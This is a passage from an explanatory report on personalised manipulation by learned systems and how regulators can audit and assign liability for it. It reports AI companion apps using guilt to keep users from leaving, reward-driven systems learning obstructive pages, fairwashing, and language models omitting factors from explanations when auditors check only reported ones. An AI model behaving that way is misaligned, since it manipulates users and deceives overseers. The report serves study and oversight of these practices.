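Most importantly for learned systems, the researchers matched the pictures by a fixed rule, having guessed in advance that introverts would respond to one scene and extroverts to another. A contextual bandit needs no such guess and can find matches that no psychologist would have thought of. The experiment tests a weak form of personalisation, so a null result there does not show how well a learned policy would do. Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks personalised manipulation is much more powerful than the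 fixed kind. The usual evidence for that view compares a personalised design with no manipulation at all. UOC's summary also groups dark patterns and manipulative personalisation together when it describes their effect on choices, which could give the impression that the study had shown a separate effect of personalisation.

### What companies and outsiders have found in deployed services

Fixed dark patterns are common. The Commission's researchers sent mystery shoppers to the most popular websites and apps in the EU and found at least one dark pattern in 97% of them. They had far more trouble establishing manipulative personalisation. According to UOC, this requires tracing which offers or rankings each consumer saw at a given time, and what data and criteria determined them. The researchers predicted that companies would combine personal data with dark patterns more often in future.

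Engineering papers are the best evidence that learned systems choose prompts for real users. Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles (2020), in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, described how the language-learning app Duolingo picks the wording of its daily reminders. People wrote the messages, and a bandit algorithm chose among them, taking into account that a message is less effective when a learner has just seen it and recovers with time. Compared with the previous method, the algorithm increased daily users by 0.5% and new-user retention by 2%. These gains are small but useful for an app with millions of users. They are also a more realistic guide than most laboratory results to what better selection adds to a service that its owners have already tuned.

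Yancey and Settles measured whether people came back, so their results do not show whether any of the successful reminders were manipulative. The same is true of Amazon's test of promotional messages that an algorithm assembled from parts. Both papers show that companies use the method and that it increases the reward. To conclude that the systems manipulated people, one has to assume that some of the available options were manipulative and that those options worked.

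Regulators can demand documents that companies don't publish. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight companies to explain how they help businesses adjust prices to individual customers, a practice it calls surveillance pricing. Its January 2025 summaries draw on documents from six of them, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Some of the tools reorder search results based on what a shopper is likely to buy. Some can draw inferences from a visitor's mouse movements or pauses in browsing, then adjust what the visitor sees, including discounts. A pharmacy, for instance, could withhold a discount from regular customers who would buy anyway and send it to customers it seems to be losing.

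In the most relevant example, which FTC staff present with a hypothetical customer, a betting site shows a pop-up of popular sporting events when a visitor lingers on the homepage or moves the cursor towards the button that closes the tab. The pop-up is meant to get the visitor to stay and place a bet. This is very close to the kind of system described in the previous section, but it would not need machine learning, since a programmer could write the rule in a line or two. The staff expressed no view on whether anyone had broken the law, and some of the companies objected that their tools were not designed or used to set individual prices.

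The FTC commissioners voted three to two to release the summaries. In his *Dissenting Statement*, Commissioner Andrew Ferguson (2025) complained that the outgoing Democratic majority was rushing out staff findings from a couple of months of documents to issue one more press release. His criticism of the timing is fair, and the summaries include a warning that they are incomplete. Although they are good evidence of what businesses can buy, they only weakly indicate how often businesses use it against their customers.

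The evidence on Snapchat comes from real notifications, but without a view of the system that sent them. In *How Snapchat's notifications manipulate users*, written for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Mohanlal (2025) recorded all 109 notifications the app sent to one account over six weeks and judged 39 of them misleading. Some looked like personal messages from another user but advertised a video. Others recommended a post "from a creator you follow", although the account followed nobody. In interviews with 13 social media users, some mistook the first kind for personal messages.

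Snapchat sent the most notifications while the account followed nobody and Mohanlal left the app unopened. This looks like an attempt to win back an absent user, which a system rewarded for return visits could well have learned, but a hand-written rule for inactive accounts would also explain it. This was also the first of six patterns of use she tested in turn on the same phone, so the account was brand new and the app may simply send more messages to newcomers. Mohanlal says only that Snapchat may be experimenting on individual users to find out what makes them click. The false notifications are serious however they were selected, and in March 2026 the group asked the Dutch consumer authority to act, as it announced in *We filed a request for enforcement with regards to Snapchat* (2026).

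Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, provide the clearest case of software manipulating people at a particular moment. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined how six popular apps responded to 1,200 goodbyes. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user was about to miss something. In separate experiments, adults who received replies like these engaged up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye as those who received neutral replies. They stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

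Here a learned system did write the replies, since the apps run on language models. It is less clear that the models learned to write clingy replies from what kept users talking. Developers may have instructed them to, or the models may have learned it from fiction and online conversation. One of the six apps, a wellbeing app, produced no such replies, so they are not inevitable with this technology.

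In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people manipulative and neutral chatbot replies side by side. Participants often accepted flattery as normal chatbot behaviour, and some recognised a manipulative reply but preferred it anyway because it was comforting or entertaining. Because the scenarios were prepared, the study is better evidence of what people notice than of what they do. But it suggests that users may not complain about this kind of manipulation, so a company relying on complaints to detect it could miss much of it.

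Companies may have better evidence than this. In *Measuring Risk 2* (2026), the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), a research centre in Washington, compared the risk assessments that Snap and YouTube published under EU law with internal documents from American lawsuits. According to KGI, both companies internally discussed and studied the risks of notifications, autoplay and other features that maximise engagement, while their public assessments concentrated on harmful content and on what users do. But in 2025, YouTube teams acknowledged that they did not know whether the app's break and bedtime reminders worked, because they had not studied this in much depth.

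## Why is the manipulation hard to see from the screen?

A shopper who suspects that a countdown timer is fake can reload the page, watch the timer restart and take two screenshots. These are good evidence because every visitor gets the same timer. A screenshot of a page that a learned system selected is much weaker evidence. It shows that one person received this version once, but not who else received it, how often, or what the system would have shown somebody else.

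In the notation used earlier, a screenshot records a single version *a*, not the policy π(*a* | *x*) behind it. We can judge a page by whether its contents deceive or pressure the reader, but to judge the policy we also need to know who sees which pages, and in particular whether the obstructive ones are shown to the people they work on.

### Nobody else has seen the page

In *Deception by Design*, the legal scholar Lauren Willis explains why this matters in court. An American court can ask how a reasonable consumer would understand an advertisement or web page, hear from an expert who has studied test subjects' responses to it, or look at a randomised experiment that measures how many people it deceives. Each method requires a specific advertisement or page. If a company has thousands of versions, each for a narrow group, the plaintiff has to pick one, and the company can answer that hardly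 anyone saw it. Suitable test subjects are also hard to find, because they have to resemble the people the system chose that version for, and usually only the company knows who those people were.

Users can sometimes gather shared evidence by comparing screens. In September 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups tested the grocery delivery service Instacart with 437 volunteers. *Same Cart, Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) describes how the volunteers shopped for the same products from the same store at the same time and sent in screenshots of the prices. TechSpot's *Instacart's algorithm is quietly charging people different prices for the same groceries* highlights a box of crackers in Seattle. Every volunteer saw a sale price of $3.99, but the "original" price beside it ranged from $5.93 to $6.69, making the discount 33% for one shopper and 40% for another. Each screen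 looked like an ordinary discount, and only the comparison gave anyone a reason to doubt the original prices. Senate Democrats then complained to the FTC's chairman that such displays could make a discount look larger or smaller depending on the shopper. The screenshots prove that the displays differed, but they can't show whether chance or something about the shopper determined who saw which price.

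### The page may no longer exist

A regulator who opens an app or website to check a complaint will see what the policy does now, which may differ from what it did when the user complained. Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December 2025 (Associated Press, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*, 2025), so nobody can now repeat the comparison. After only a month, the travel site Orbitz dropped an algorithm that steered Mac users towards expensive hotels.

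A page can also disappear for one user while others still see it. In spring 2014, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues tracked the hotel searches of a set of test profiles on Expedia for *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*. The site was randomly sorting visitors into at least three groups and showing two of them more expensive hotels near the top of the results. On 21 April the profiles changed groups, and the researchers could not tell why. A customer who complained about expensive results on the 20th might have been unable to reproduce them the next day.

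In those cases the company at least decided to run or end a test. A system that keeps learning can change what it shows without any such decision, as Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024) point out in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*. There may therefore be no date on which anyone changed the page.

### A harmless page at a bad moment

If a betting app offers a free bet to everyone on its homepage, that is ordinary marketing. But a policy might learn that the offer earns the most at two in the morning, from customers who have just lost more than they usually stake, and show it to them then. The page would be identical, every word on it would be true, and the customer could close it with one tap. The offer would be objectionable because of who receives it and when, and a screenshot shows neither.

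The company might answer that it is only making its offers relevant, as a shop does when it advertises umbrellas on a wet day. Sometimes that will be right. It depends on whether the policy responds to what people want or to the moments when they are worst at refusing. To find out, an investigator would have to see what the same policy shows customers who have not just lost money.

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue in *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief on the proposed EU law of that name, that existing EU consumer rules focus on influences on particular choices and so miss the conditions that produce them, above all the conflict between the provider's commercial interests and the user's. They conclude that whole services can be hostile to their users. One can object to the timing of the free bet without accepting that conclusion, but their criticism of the rules still applies, because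 an investigator who examines only the offer will find nothing wrong.

### What the user would have done otherwise

A subscriber who sees a guilt-inducing page while cancelling and decides to stay can't tell whether the page changed her decision. Its effect on her is the difference between *Y*(guilt), what she does after seeing it, and *Y*(plain), what she would have done after seeing a plain page. She can observe only one of these, because she can't repeat her first attempt to cancel with the other page.

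Asking the user is not a reliable way to detect the manipulation either. *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026), a study of dark patterns on car screens, found that the subtler ones were less likely to make people suspicious. A user who suspected nothing will probably say that she changed her mind, and she may be right.

Random assignment solves part of this problem by comparing groups instead of individuals. In the earlier cancellation example, the comparison shows that the guilt page kept at least 40 subscribers who would otherwise have left, but nobody, including the company, can tell which ones.

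Outsiders cannot observe what the system would have shown the same person if something about them had been different, or what that person would have done on seeing a different page. Test profiles can help with the first problem, although Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) note in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that an outside auditor can't rerun the algorithm on changed inputs and has to compare separate accounts. Test profiles cannot help with the second, because there is no real person behind them who wants to cancel a subscription. Researchers could show the page to volunteers in a laboratory, but Willis objects that they can't recreate the moment when it reached its target. The page may have no effect on paid participants during the day even if it works on tired people at midnight.

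### How many profiles it takes to see a page once

Finding out what the system shows is the easier task, but it still takes a lot of profiles. Suppose a service gives an obstructive page to 2% of users, chosen at random. Each test profile has a 98% chance of missing it, so the probability that *n* independent profiles all miss it is

0.98ⁿ.

With 50 profiles this is 36%. To have a 95% chance of at least one sighting, the researcher needs 0.98ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which means

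*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3,

or 149 profiles. A handy approximation is three divided by the share of users who get the page. A page that goes to one user in a thousand takes about 3,000 profiles.

The same calculation limits what a researcher can conclude from finding no manipulation. If 149 profiles all receive the plain page, the researcher can reasonably infer that a randomly assigned manipulative page reaches no more than about 2% of users. On a service with 50 million users, that could still be a million people.

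The profiles also have to be independent. Expedia assigned its buckets by cookie, the small file that identifies a returning browser. If one profile visited 149 times with the same cookie, it would get the same bucket each time until the site reshuffled the buckets, so the visits would count as roughly one observation.

Testing with more profiles doesn't help if the page depends on a trait that none of them has. For example, the system might show it only to people who have subscribed for three years and have opened the cancellation page twice before. A million profiles created last week would all miss it. Hannak and colleagues say that their method can identify personalisation but can't establish its absence, because a site may respond to something they did not test.

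Volunteers have real histories. If 2% of subscribers have the trait and the system shows the page to all of them, 149 randomly chosen volunteers give the same 95% chance that at least one will see it. If the system shows the page to only half of those subscribers, it takes 299 volunteers. These figures assume that the volunteers are typical subscribers, which people who sign up to investigate a company may not be.

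### How many it takes to compare two groups

One sighting proves that a page exists. To show that the policy treats two groups differently, say older and younger customers, a researcher has to estimate how often each group gets the page. If the true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of profiles needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

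The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Rate in one group | Rate in the other | Profiles per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 17 | 34 |
| 2% | 10% | 135 | 270 |
| 10% | 20% | 197 | 394 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,139 | 2,278 |

The formula somewhat underestimates the number of profiles needed when the expected counts are small, as in the top two rows. The gap between the rates matters most, since halving it roughly quadruples that number. Exposing a policy that gives older customers the obstructive page twice as often as younger ones could take more than 2,000 profiles if the page is rare in both groups. Researchers also rarely know in advance which trait matters. According to *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), each dimension they add means either a larger sample, which takes more time and money,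 or less precise findings.

Pooling all users to get a larger sample can hide the effect. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 automated accounts on the social network X, based on 14 invented personas. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions for reacting to posts, but some displayed a different age, gender or location. Averaged over all the personas, these changes made almost no reliable difference to the posts the accounts received. Within personas they did make a difference, and the same change could shift the results in opposite directions for different personas. Of 252 comparisons, 26 were significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 13. The researchers rightly don't rely on any single comparison, but their joint tests also indicate that the effects were real.

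The study used 20 accounts per group, which, judging by the table, is enough to detect only the largest differences. But each account recorded around 180 posts. An audit of cancellation pages would get far less information from each account, because a subscriber cancels only once.

### Differences that have nothing to do with the trait

Expedia can show a Windows user and a Mac user different hotels for reasons unrelated to their computers. When Hannak and colleagues ran two identical profiles there as a check, the results never matched, because the profiles had landed in different buckets. A profile that deleted its cookies after every search landed in the three known buckets 62%, 21% and 9% of the time. At those rates, two identical new visitors would land in different buckets about 56% of the time, so a researcher comparing one Windows user with one Mac user would find a difference unrelated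 to the computer more than half the time.

Other differences are real but easy to attribute to the wrong cause. On the travel site Cheaptickets, people who had logged in saw different prices for about 5% of hotels, on average $12 lower. A researcher who compared a logged-in "loyal customer" with a logged-out "newcomer" might think that the site was rewarding loyalty, when having an account was enough. Location can also mislead. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) tested a range of user characteristics on Google and Bing and found that only being logged in and the location of the user's internet address had measurable effects. The previous search can also affect results. Someone in Boston who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothes shop Urban Outfitters also got results for the shop's Hawaiian branches.

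The usual remedy is to duplicate one profile and measure how much the two copies' results differ. Only differences beyond that level count as personalisation. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014) adds random assignment and a permutation test. Suppose 8 of 10 profiles with some trait get the obstructive page, compared with 2 of 10 without it. The researcher shuffles the trait labels among the 20 profiles many times and counts how often this produces a gap at least as large in the same direction. In this example, about 1.2% of arrangements do, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

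A service may also treat test traffic differently from real users, in which case even a careful comparison describes only what test profiles receive.

### Designs that everyone sees

Many harmful designs are shown to every user, and an ordinary screenshot is still enough to document them. The Commission's mystery shoppers found dark patterns on nearly every popular site they visited. Regulators have also acted on such evidence. Leiser and Santos describe a coordinated European action that led Booking.com and Expedia to change how they presented their offers, and report that pre-ticked consent boxes have become less common since courts prohibited them. A regulator with limited staff could sensibly deal with these designs before looking for hidden ones.

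Screenshots can be enough even for a page that few people see, if the fault is on the page itself. A false countdown is false no matter who sees it, so one recipient can prove the deception with two screenshots, though not how many others it reached. Willis therefore goes too far when she writes that personalised design effectively makes the leading methods of proof obsolete, because they still work for a false statement that someone has captured.

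Audits of the screen work less well when the fault is that something is missing. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026), a software agent reliably found patterns that were visible on one page but caught only 40.5% of cases where information was hidden. Audits fail when the manipulation is in the timing, as with a free bet offered at two in the morning, because there is nothing on the page to find. If regulators pursue only what everyone can see, companies will have less to fear from a design that a system shows to a few people at the right moment.

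## Would explaining the model show whether it manipulates?

Suppose a regulator gains access to the company and asks why the system showed a subscriber page B when she tried to cancel at two in the morning. The engineers run a standard explanation tool and reply that the late hour raised page B's score. Even if this is true, the regulator still doesn't know whether page B manipulated the subscriber.

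### What feature attribution returns

The tool performs feature attribution, which divides a model's score for one case among the inputs that produced it. Say the model predicts the chance that a customer will stay after seeing page B. Its average prediction is 12%, and its prediction for this customer is 30%, so the tool has 18 percentage points to divide up. With invented numbers, it might return this:

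| Input | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Late-night session | +11 points |
| Opened the cancellation page before | +5 points |
| Length of subscription | +2 points |

Page B could offer a cheaper plan, which suits the shift workers who tend to log in late, or it could hide the cancel link so that tired people give up looking for it. If customers stay at the same rates in both cases, the model will learn the same scores and the tool will return the same table. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to look at the page and find out what happened to the people who saw it.

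A simpler model would not help. The best policy in the earlier cancellation example is just to show the guilt page to hesitant users and the plain page to everyone else. Anyone can understand that policy without learning whether the guilt page is manipulative.

Attribution is more useful when the objection is to the targeting. If an attribution tool showed that recent losses raised the score of the free bet offered at two in the morning, that would be important evidence. But the investigator would have to be sure that the tool had described the model correctly.

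### Why the numbers are easy to misread

The contributions in an explanation add up to the difference between this customer's score and the average. Most people would take "+11 points for a late-night session" to mean that a later session gets a higher score, but a positive contribution doesn't show that. Suppose the score depends only on the hour, averages 12%, peaks at 40% at midnight and has fallen to 30% by two. For a session at two, the hour gets +18 points, even though the score would be lower at three. At an hour when the score equals the average, the contribution is zero, however steeply the score is changing.

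*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods whose contributions add up in this way and which treat each input separately when inputs do not interact. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, meet both conditions. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone using such a method is not guaranteed to do better than random guessing about how the score responds to a change in one input. This is a worst-case result and does not apply to simple linear models, but the researchers also found failures on eight standard datasets.

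Their remedy is to decide exactly what to ask and then run the model many times. To test whether recent losses trigger the free bet, an investigator can run the policy on the same customer's data with and without the losses and compare how often it offers the bet. This is easy for anyone who can run the policy on chosen inputs.

### Explanations that do not match the model

The methods also disagree with one another. In a benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* (2026), no attribution method was best in every setting, so a company that picks one by reputation may get plausible but wrong explanations. Testing the explanations only partly solves this, because different tests of how well an explanation matches a model can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows.

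This leaves the company a good deal of choice. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a company whose interests conflict with the recipient's can use this ambiguity to give explanations that nobody can contest, even without gaming a particular method. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes an outright form of cheating called "fairwashing", in which a company builds a second model that makes nearly the same decisions as an unfair one but produces innocent-looking explanations. The research is about discrimination, but a company could use the same trick to attribute its choice of cancellation page to how long the customer has subscribed.

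An auditor can ask a language model why it designed a page as it did, but the answer is not reliable evidence of how the model produced the page. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines what happens when an auditor can check only some of the factors behind a decision. If the auditor checks the factors that the model reports, leaving a factor out protects it from scrutiny. Reserving a small share of the checks for factors chosen without regard to the report removes this advantage, and results from five language models were consistent with that. The models did not reliably work out the incentive on their own, but they followed it once the researchers explained it. An auditor of a betting app should therefore test whether a user's recent losses affect the design, even if the company's explanation never mentions them.

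### When the explanation is part of the interface

Explanations shown to users are part of the interface, so they can also be designed to manipulate. In *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019) imagine how explanations could mislead. In one example, a travel site starts a countdown on a price as soon as the customer opens the explanation for a recommendation. In another, a shop explains its recommendation only after the customer has placed an order. In a third, an explanation lists a few harmless factors after the phrase "based on factors such as" and omits the sensitive ones. The researchers warn that a legal right to an explanation could lead to more designs like these, much as privacy rules led to tedious cookie menus.

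These are thought experiments, and the paper does not measure how common such screens are. However, there is some evidence that companies could profit from empty explanations. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) cites user studies in which merely adding explanations increased people's trust in automated decisions and made the decisions seem fairer. It also describes an illusion of control, which can arise when a user acts on an explanation after the company has updated the model. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) points out that such effects can occur without bad intentions. If a selection system also chose the wording of explanations and were rewarded for completed bookings, it would favour whichever wording led to the most bookings, whether or not it was accurate.

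Even honest designers struggle to explain a model by its inputs, because listing hundreds overwhelms the reader and listing only three gives a distorted picture. It may be better to disclose other information. In *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems*, Schelenz, Segal and Gal (2020) recommend that companies also disclose the designer's goals and how the model may affect the user. A subscriber would learn more from "We chose this page because it reduces cancellations" than from the attribution table.

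### What would count as evidence of manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* sets out four criteria used in definitions of manipulation. Each requires different evidence, shown here for a cancellation page.

| Criterion | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Did influencing customers increase the reward in training? | The reward, the training data and the available pages |
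| Intent | Did the system show the page because of its effect on customers? | The system's estimates for the pages it rejected, and how it behaves if the effect disappears |
| Covertness | Were customers unaware of how the page was influencing them? | Studies of customers |
| Harm | Did the page leave customers worse off than they would otherwise have been? | Randomised comparisons, later cancellations and customers' own wishes |

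Incentive is the easiest to establish. An analyst draws a causal diagram and looks for a path from the system's choice to its reward that passes through the customer. For example, a buried link makes the customer give up on cancelling, so the subscription continues and the system is rewarded. Knowing the reward alone is not enough, since a language model may simply be imitating obstructive designs. An incentive is also weak evidence of manipulation, because every system rewarded for retention has an incentive to influence customers, including one that has learned only to make good offers.

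In the paper, a system has intent if it reliably acts on its incentives, even if it has no mind. Under one test the paper discusses, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a system intends an action if it had alternatives and expected none of them to serve its objective better. This is hard to check in a large language model because its expectations are not written down anywhere. It may be quite easy in a contextual bandit if the company has stored the bandit's estimates. An estimate of 30% for the guilt page and 10% for the plain one would show that the system preferred the guilt page for its results. Showing the guilt page while trying options at random would be closer to an accident.

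A system that shows a customer a good offer would also pass this test. A sharper test is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. This adapts an idea the paper takes from Kenton and colleagues. An auditor could retrain the system on altered data in which burying the link no longer retains any customers. If the system then stops showing that page, the buried link was the reason it had shown the page before.

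Whether an interface manipulates covertly depends on what customers understand, so inspecting the model cannot establish it. Asking customers is not straightforward, partly because people tend to agree with leading questions.

To establish harm, the investigator needs a baseline. A video feed has no obvious one, since nobody knows how a person's tastes would have developed without it. For a cancellation page, the plain page can serve as the baseline, but staying is not in itself a harm. The paper suggests asking users what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, and asking later whether they approve of how they have changed. Without looking inside the model, a subscription company could ask people who come to cancel what they want, assign them one of the two pages at random, and a month later ask those who stayed whether they are glad they did.

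These criteria help an investigator decide where to look, but they do not specify how much of each is enough. According to the paper, there was no broadly accepted method in 2023 for demonstrating manipulation, even with access to a model's internals. The 2026 work on explanations described above does not provide one, because it measures whether an explanation matches the model.

### How much access is enough?

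Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor chooses inputs and sees the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, while white-box access gives a full view and the ability to retrain the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers surrounding material such as code, documentation, training data and the company's own tests. They argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and a developer who knows the test can correct the tested answers without fixing the system itself.

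*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access because queries show how the actual system behaves, whatever is inside it, and carry less risk than deeper access. But the paper defends black-box access as a minimum and leaves open when auditors need more, so supporters of black-box access and of deeper access disagree less than it seems.

Both sides also have in mind better access than outside researchers usually get. An auditor who can query a betting app's policy directly can input that a profile has just lost more than it usually stakes and see which offer comes back, which a researcher with test accounts can't do. For a system that picks from six finished pages, such queries would answer most questions about which users see which page. They would not reveal the reward, or whether the company's own tests had already shown that customers regretted staying.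 To learn those things, the auditor needs outside-the-box access, which bears on more of the four criteria than the model's internals do.

White-box access becomes more valuable when a language model writes the pages. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot suspected of pandering to users' politics. If a second program, trained to read the chatbot's internal signals, cannot tell whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. An auditor could use the same method to check whether the page-writing model's internal signals show that a user has money trouble. If the second program finds no sign of it, that is evidence against the suspicion that the model targets people in debt, although the program might be too weak to detect the signs. AHit would show that the model has the information, but not that it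 uses it against anyone.

### Easier to question than a manager

A human designer's reasons can be harder to examine than a model's. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that a hiring manager accused of discrimination may lie about her reasons or may not know them herself. If the firm used an algorithm and kept the trained model, its training data and its objective, an investigator can see which outcome it was built to predict, change an applicant's sex and run it again, or retrain it with a different objective. The firm will also find it harder to invent a respectable motive afterwards if the algorithm's objective contradicts the firm's other records.

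An investigator could examine a cancellation system in the same way and measure what the company gains from the manipulation more precisely than any manager could. In the earlier example, the company would lose 40 more of every 1,000 subscribers who came to cancel if it removed the guilt page.

Manipulation is harder to test for than discrimination because no input is labelled "manipulation", whereas an investigator looking for sex discrimination knows which input to change. Kleinberg and colleagues also caution that these algorithms are built to predict outcomes, so an input may matter only because it is correlated with something else. The late hour might matter because customers are tired, or because many of them are shift workers.

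### What records could reveal

An investigator can learn much of what they need from records of the reward, the approved pages and the choice made on each visit, which the company can store and hand over. The technical difficulty is explaining why a large model produces the scores it does, or why a language model wrote a particular sentence. Even without that explanation, an investigator can answer many practical questions by running the model on altered inputs.

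The records needed to explain the model may not exist. Kleinberg and colleagues limit their argument to systems whose data and learned rules stay fixed and stored, which they say is often not true of web search and online advertising. Those systems update so quickly that companies may not save enough to reconstruct what the systems were doing at a given moment. A system that keeps learning which cancellation page to show has the same problem, so even a cooperative company may be unable to say which rule chose a subscriber's page last March. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the law could require companies to keep such records. This could be expensive, but they note that after the 2008 financial crisis the United States required firms to record every transaction in a $400 trillion swaps market.

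## Who is liable when no person chose the design, and how can a user contest it?

Suppose a company's records show that a bandit algorithm learned to give hesitant subscribers the guilt page. The company might accept this and still deny responsibility, because no employee chose the page for those people or knew they were getting it.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias set out the argument behind this defence in 2004. He reasoned that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning during use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour, and nobody deserves the blame if it does harm. Matthias called this a responsibility gap and thought society would have to accept it or stop using such machines.

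The usual reply is that people still chose the system's reward, the pages it could show and the data about subscribers, and then switched it on. If a manager had picked each subscriber's page by hand, we would hold the company responsible, and it seems no less responsible when software picks the page instead.

This reply is convincing for a system that picks from a few finished pages. Matthias's argument only works if the harmful *kind* of behaviour was unforeseeable. Anyone could have predicted that the system would use the guilt page if it kept people subscribed, even without knowing which subscriber would see it on which night. The reply is weaker when a language model writes the pages. A company that had told the model to avoid pressure and checked a sample of its work might still not have foreseen what the model wrote next. That excuse gets harder to make as more studies find models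 putting deceptive patterns into ordinary shop pages.

Courts often hold companies liable for harm without finding anyone at fault, as with injuries from defective products. So even if Matthias is right about blame, a legislature can still decide who pays.

### Which company answers for the page?

Several companies may have contributed to one page. In a hypothetical case, a vendor sells testing software set by default to maximise the number of people still subscribed after 30 days. A subscription site buys the software, connects it to another company's language model and approves the first few pages. The model later writes the guilt page. The vendor can reply that it never saw the page, the model's provider can reply that it didn't know what the software was set to maximise, and the site can reply that it wrote neither the page nor the rule for showing it.

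Under EU consumer law, the customer doesn't have to work out who was responsible for the design. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the general EU law against unfair treatment of consumers, applies to the business she deals with and to anyone acting on its behalf. The site cannot avoid liability by blaming its suppliers, although it may be able to recover money from them under its contracts.

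The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, spreads responsibility more widely. It distinguishes the provider of a system, here probably the vendor, from the deployer, the business that uses it. In its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, the European Commission expects each company to take the measures it is best placed to take. Providers should build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse and exclude prohibited uses in their terms, and deployers must not bypass those safeguards. The ban on manipulation does not name either role, so PYMNTS's *Prohibited practices under the AI Act* interprets it as covering any entity that markets a prohibited system or puts it into service.

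A vendor may also be responsible under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The leading case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. According to Mondaq, a German court asked whether there is an automated decision when SCHUFA produces the score but its client decides whether to offer a contract. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the client draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor that scores subscribers by how easily they can be kept might be making a decision about them if its clients simply act on the score. But the rule covers only decisions that significantly affect people, and a cancellation page may not do so.

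### Do the prohibitions require intent?

None of the main prohibitions requires proof that a person meant to manipulate anyone, although the AI Act's wording leaves some room for argument.

| Law | Who must comply | What an authority or claimant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| UCPD, general test | Businesses dealing with consumers | The practice falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's decision |
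| Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 25 | Online platforms, except small ones | The interface deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs free and informed decisions |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Providers and deployers of AI systems | A subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique materially distorts behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm |
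| US Federal Trade Commission Act, deception | Most US businesses | The practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, unfairness | Most US businesses | The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh |

The UCPD expressly allows courts to stop a practice without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss. In 2015 the CJEU applied it to the Hungarian cable company UPC, which had given a customer the wrong date when he wanted to end his subscription. UPC argued that this was a mistake affecting one person. The Court held that the information could be a misleading practice even though the error was unintentional and affected only one customer. This helps anyone complaining about a personalised page, because the company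 can't defend a false statement by showing that hardly anyone else received it.

For practices that are not misleading, the UCPD's standard of professional diligence is roughly the care one can expect of an honest business. This is close to the earlier question of what a reasonable company should have expected its system to learn. One factor in the UCPD's separate test for aggressive practices is whether the business put up onerous barriers to ending a contract, so that test could apply to an obstructive cancellation page whether a person or an AI system selected it.

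Knowledge does matter for another factor, whether the trader exploited a serious misfortune "of which the trader is aware". A betting company's system might offer free bets to people who have just lost heavily. The company has a record of the losses, but perhaps no employee has looked at it. It is unclear whether a business is aware of a fact that only its software has used, and if it is not, a company could protect itself by not checking its records.

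The AI Act's ban is the one most clearly aimed at learned systems, and it covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. However, the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. The Commission interprets it as covering techniques that are designed to undermine free choice or objectively aim to do so, whatever the provider wanted. It says a system might learn such techniques from training data or because they earn more reward. For the first possibility, it cites *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, whose four criteria the previous section described. The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, so a company could still argue that a technique is "purposefully" manipulative only if someone intended it to be.

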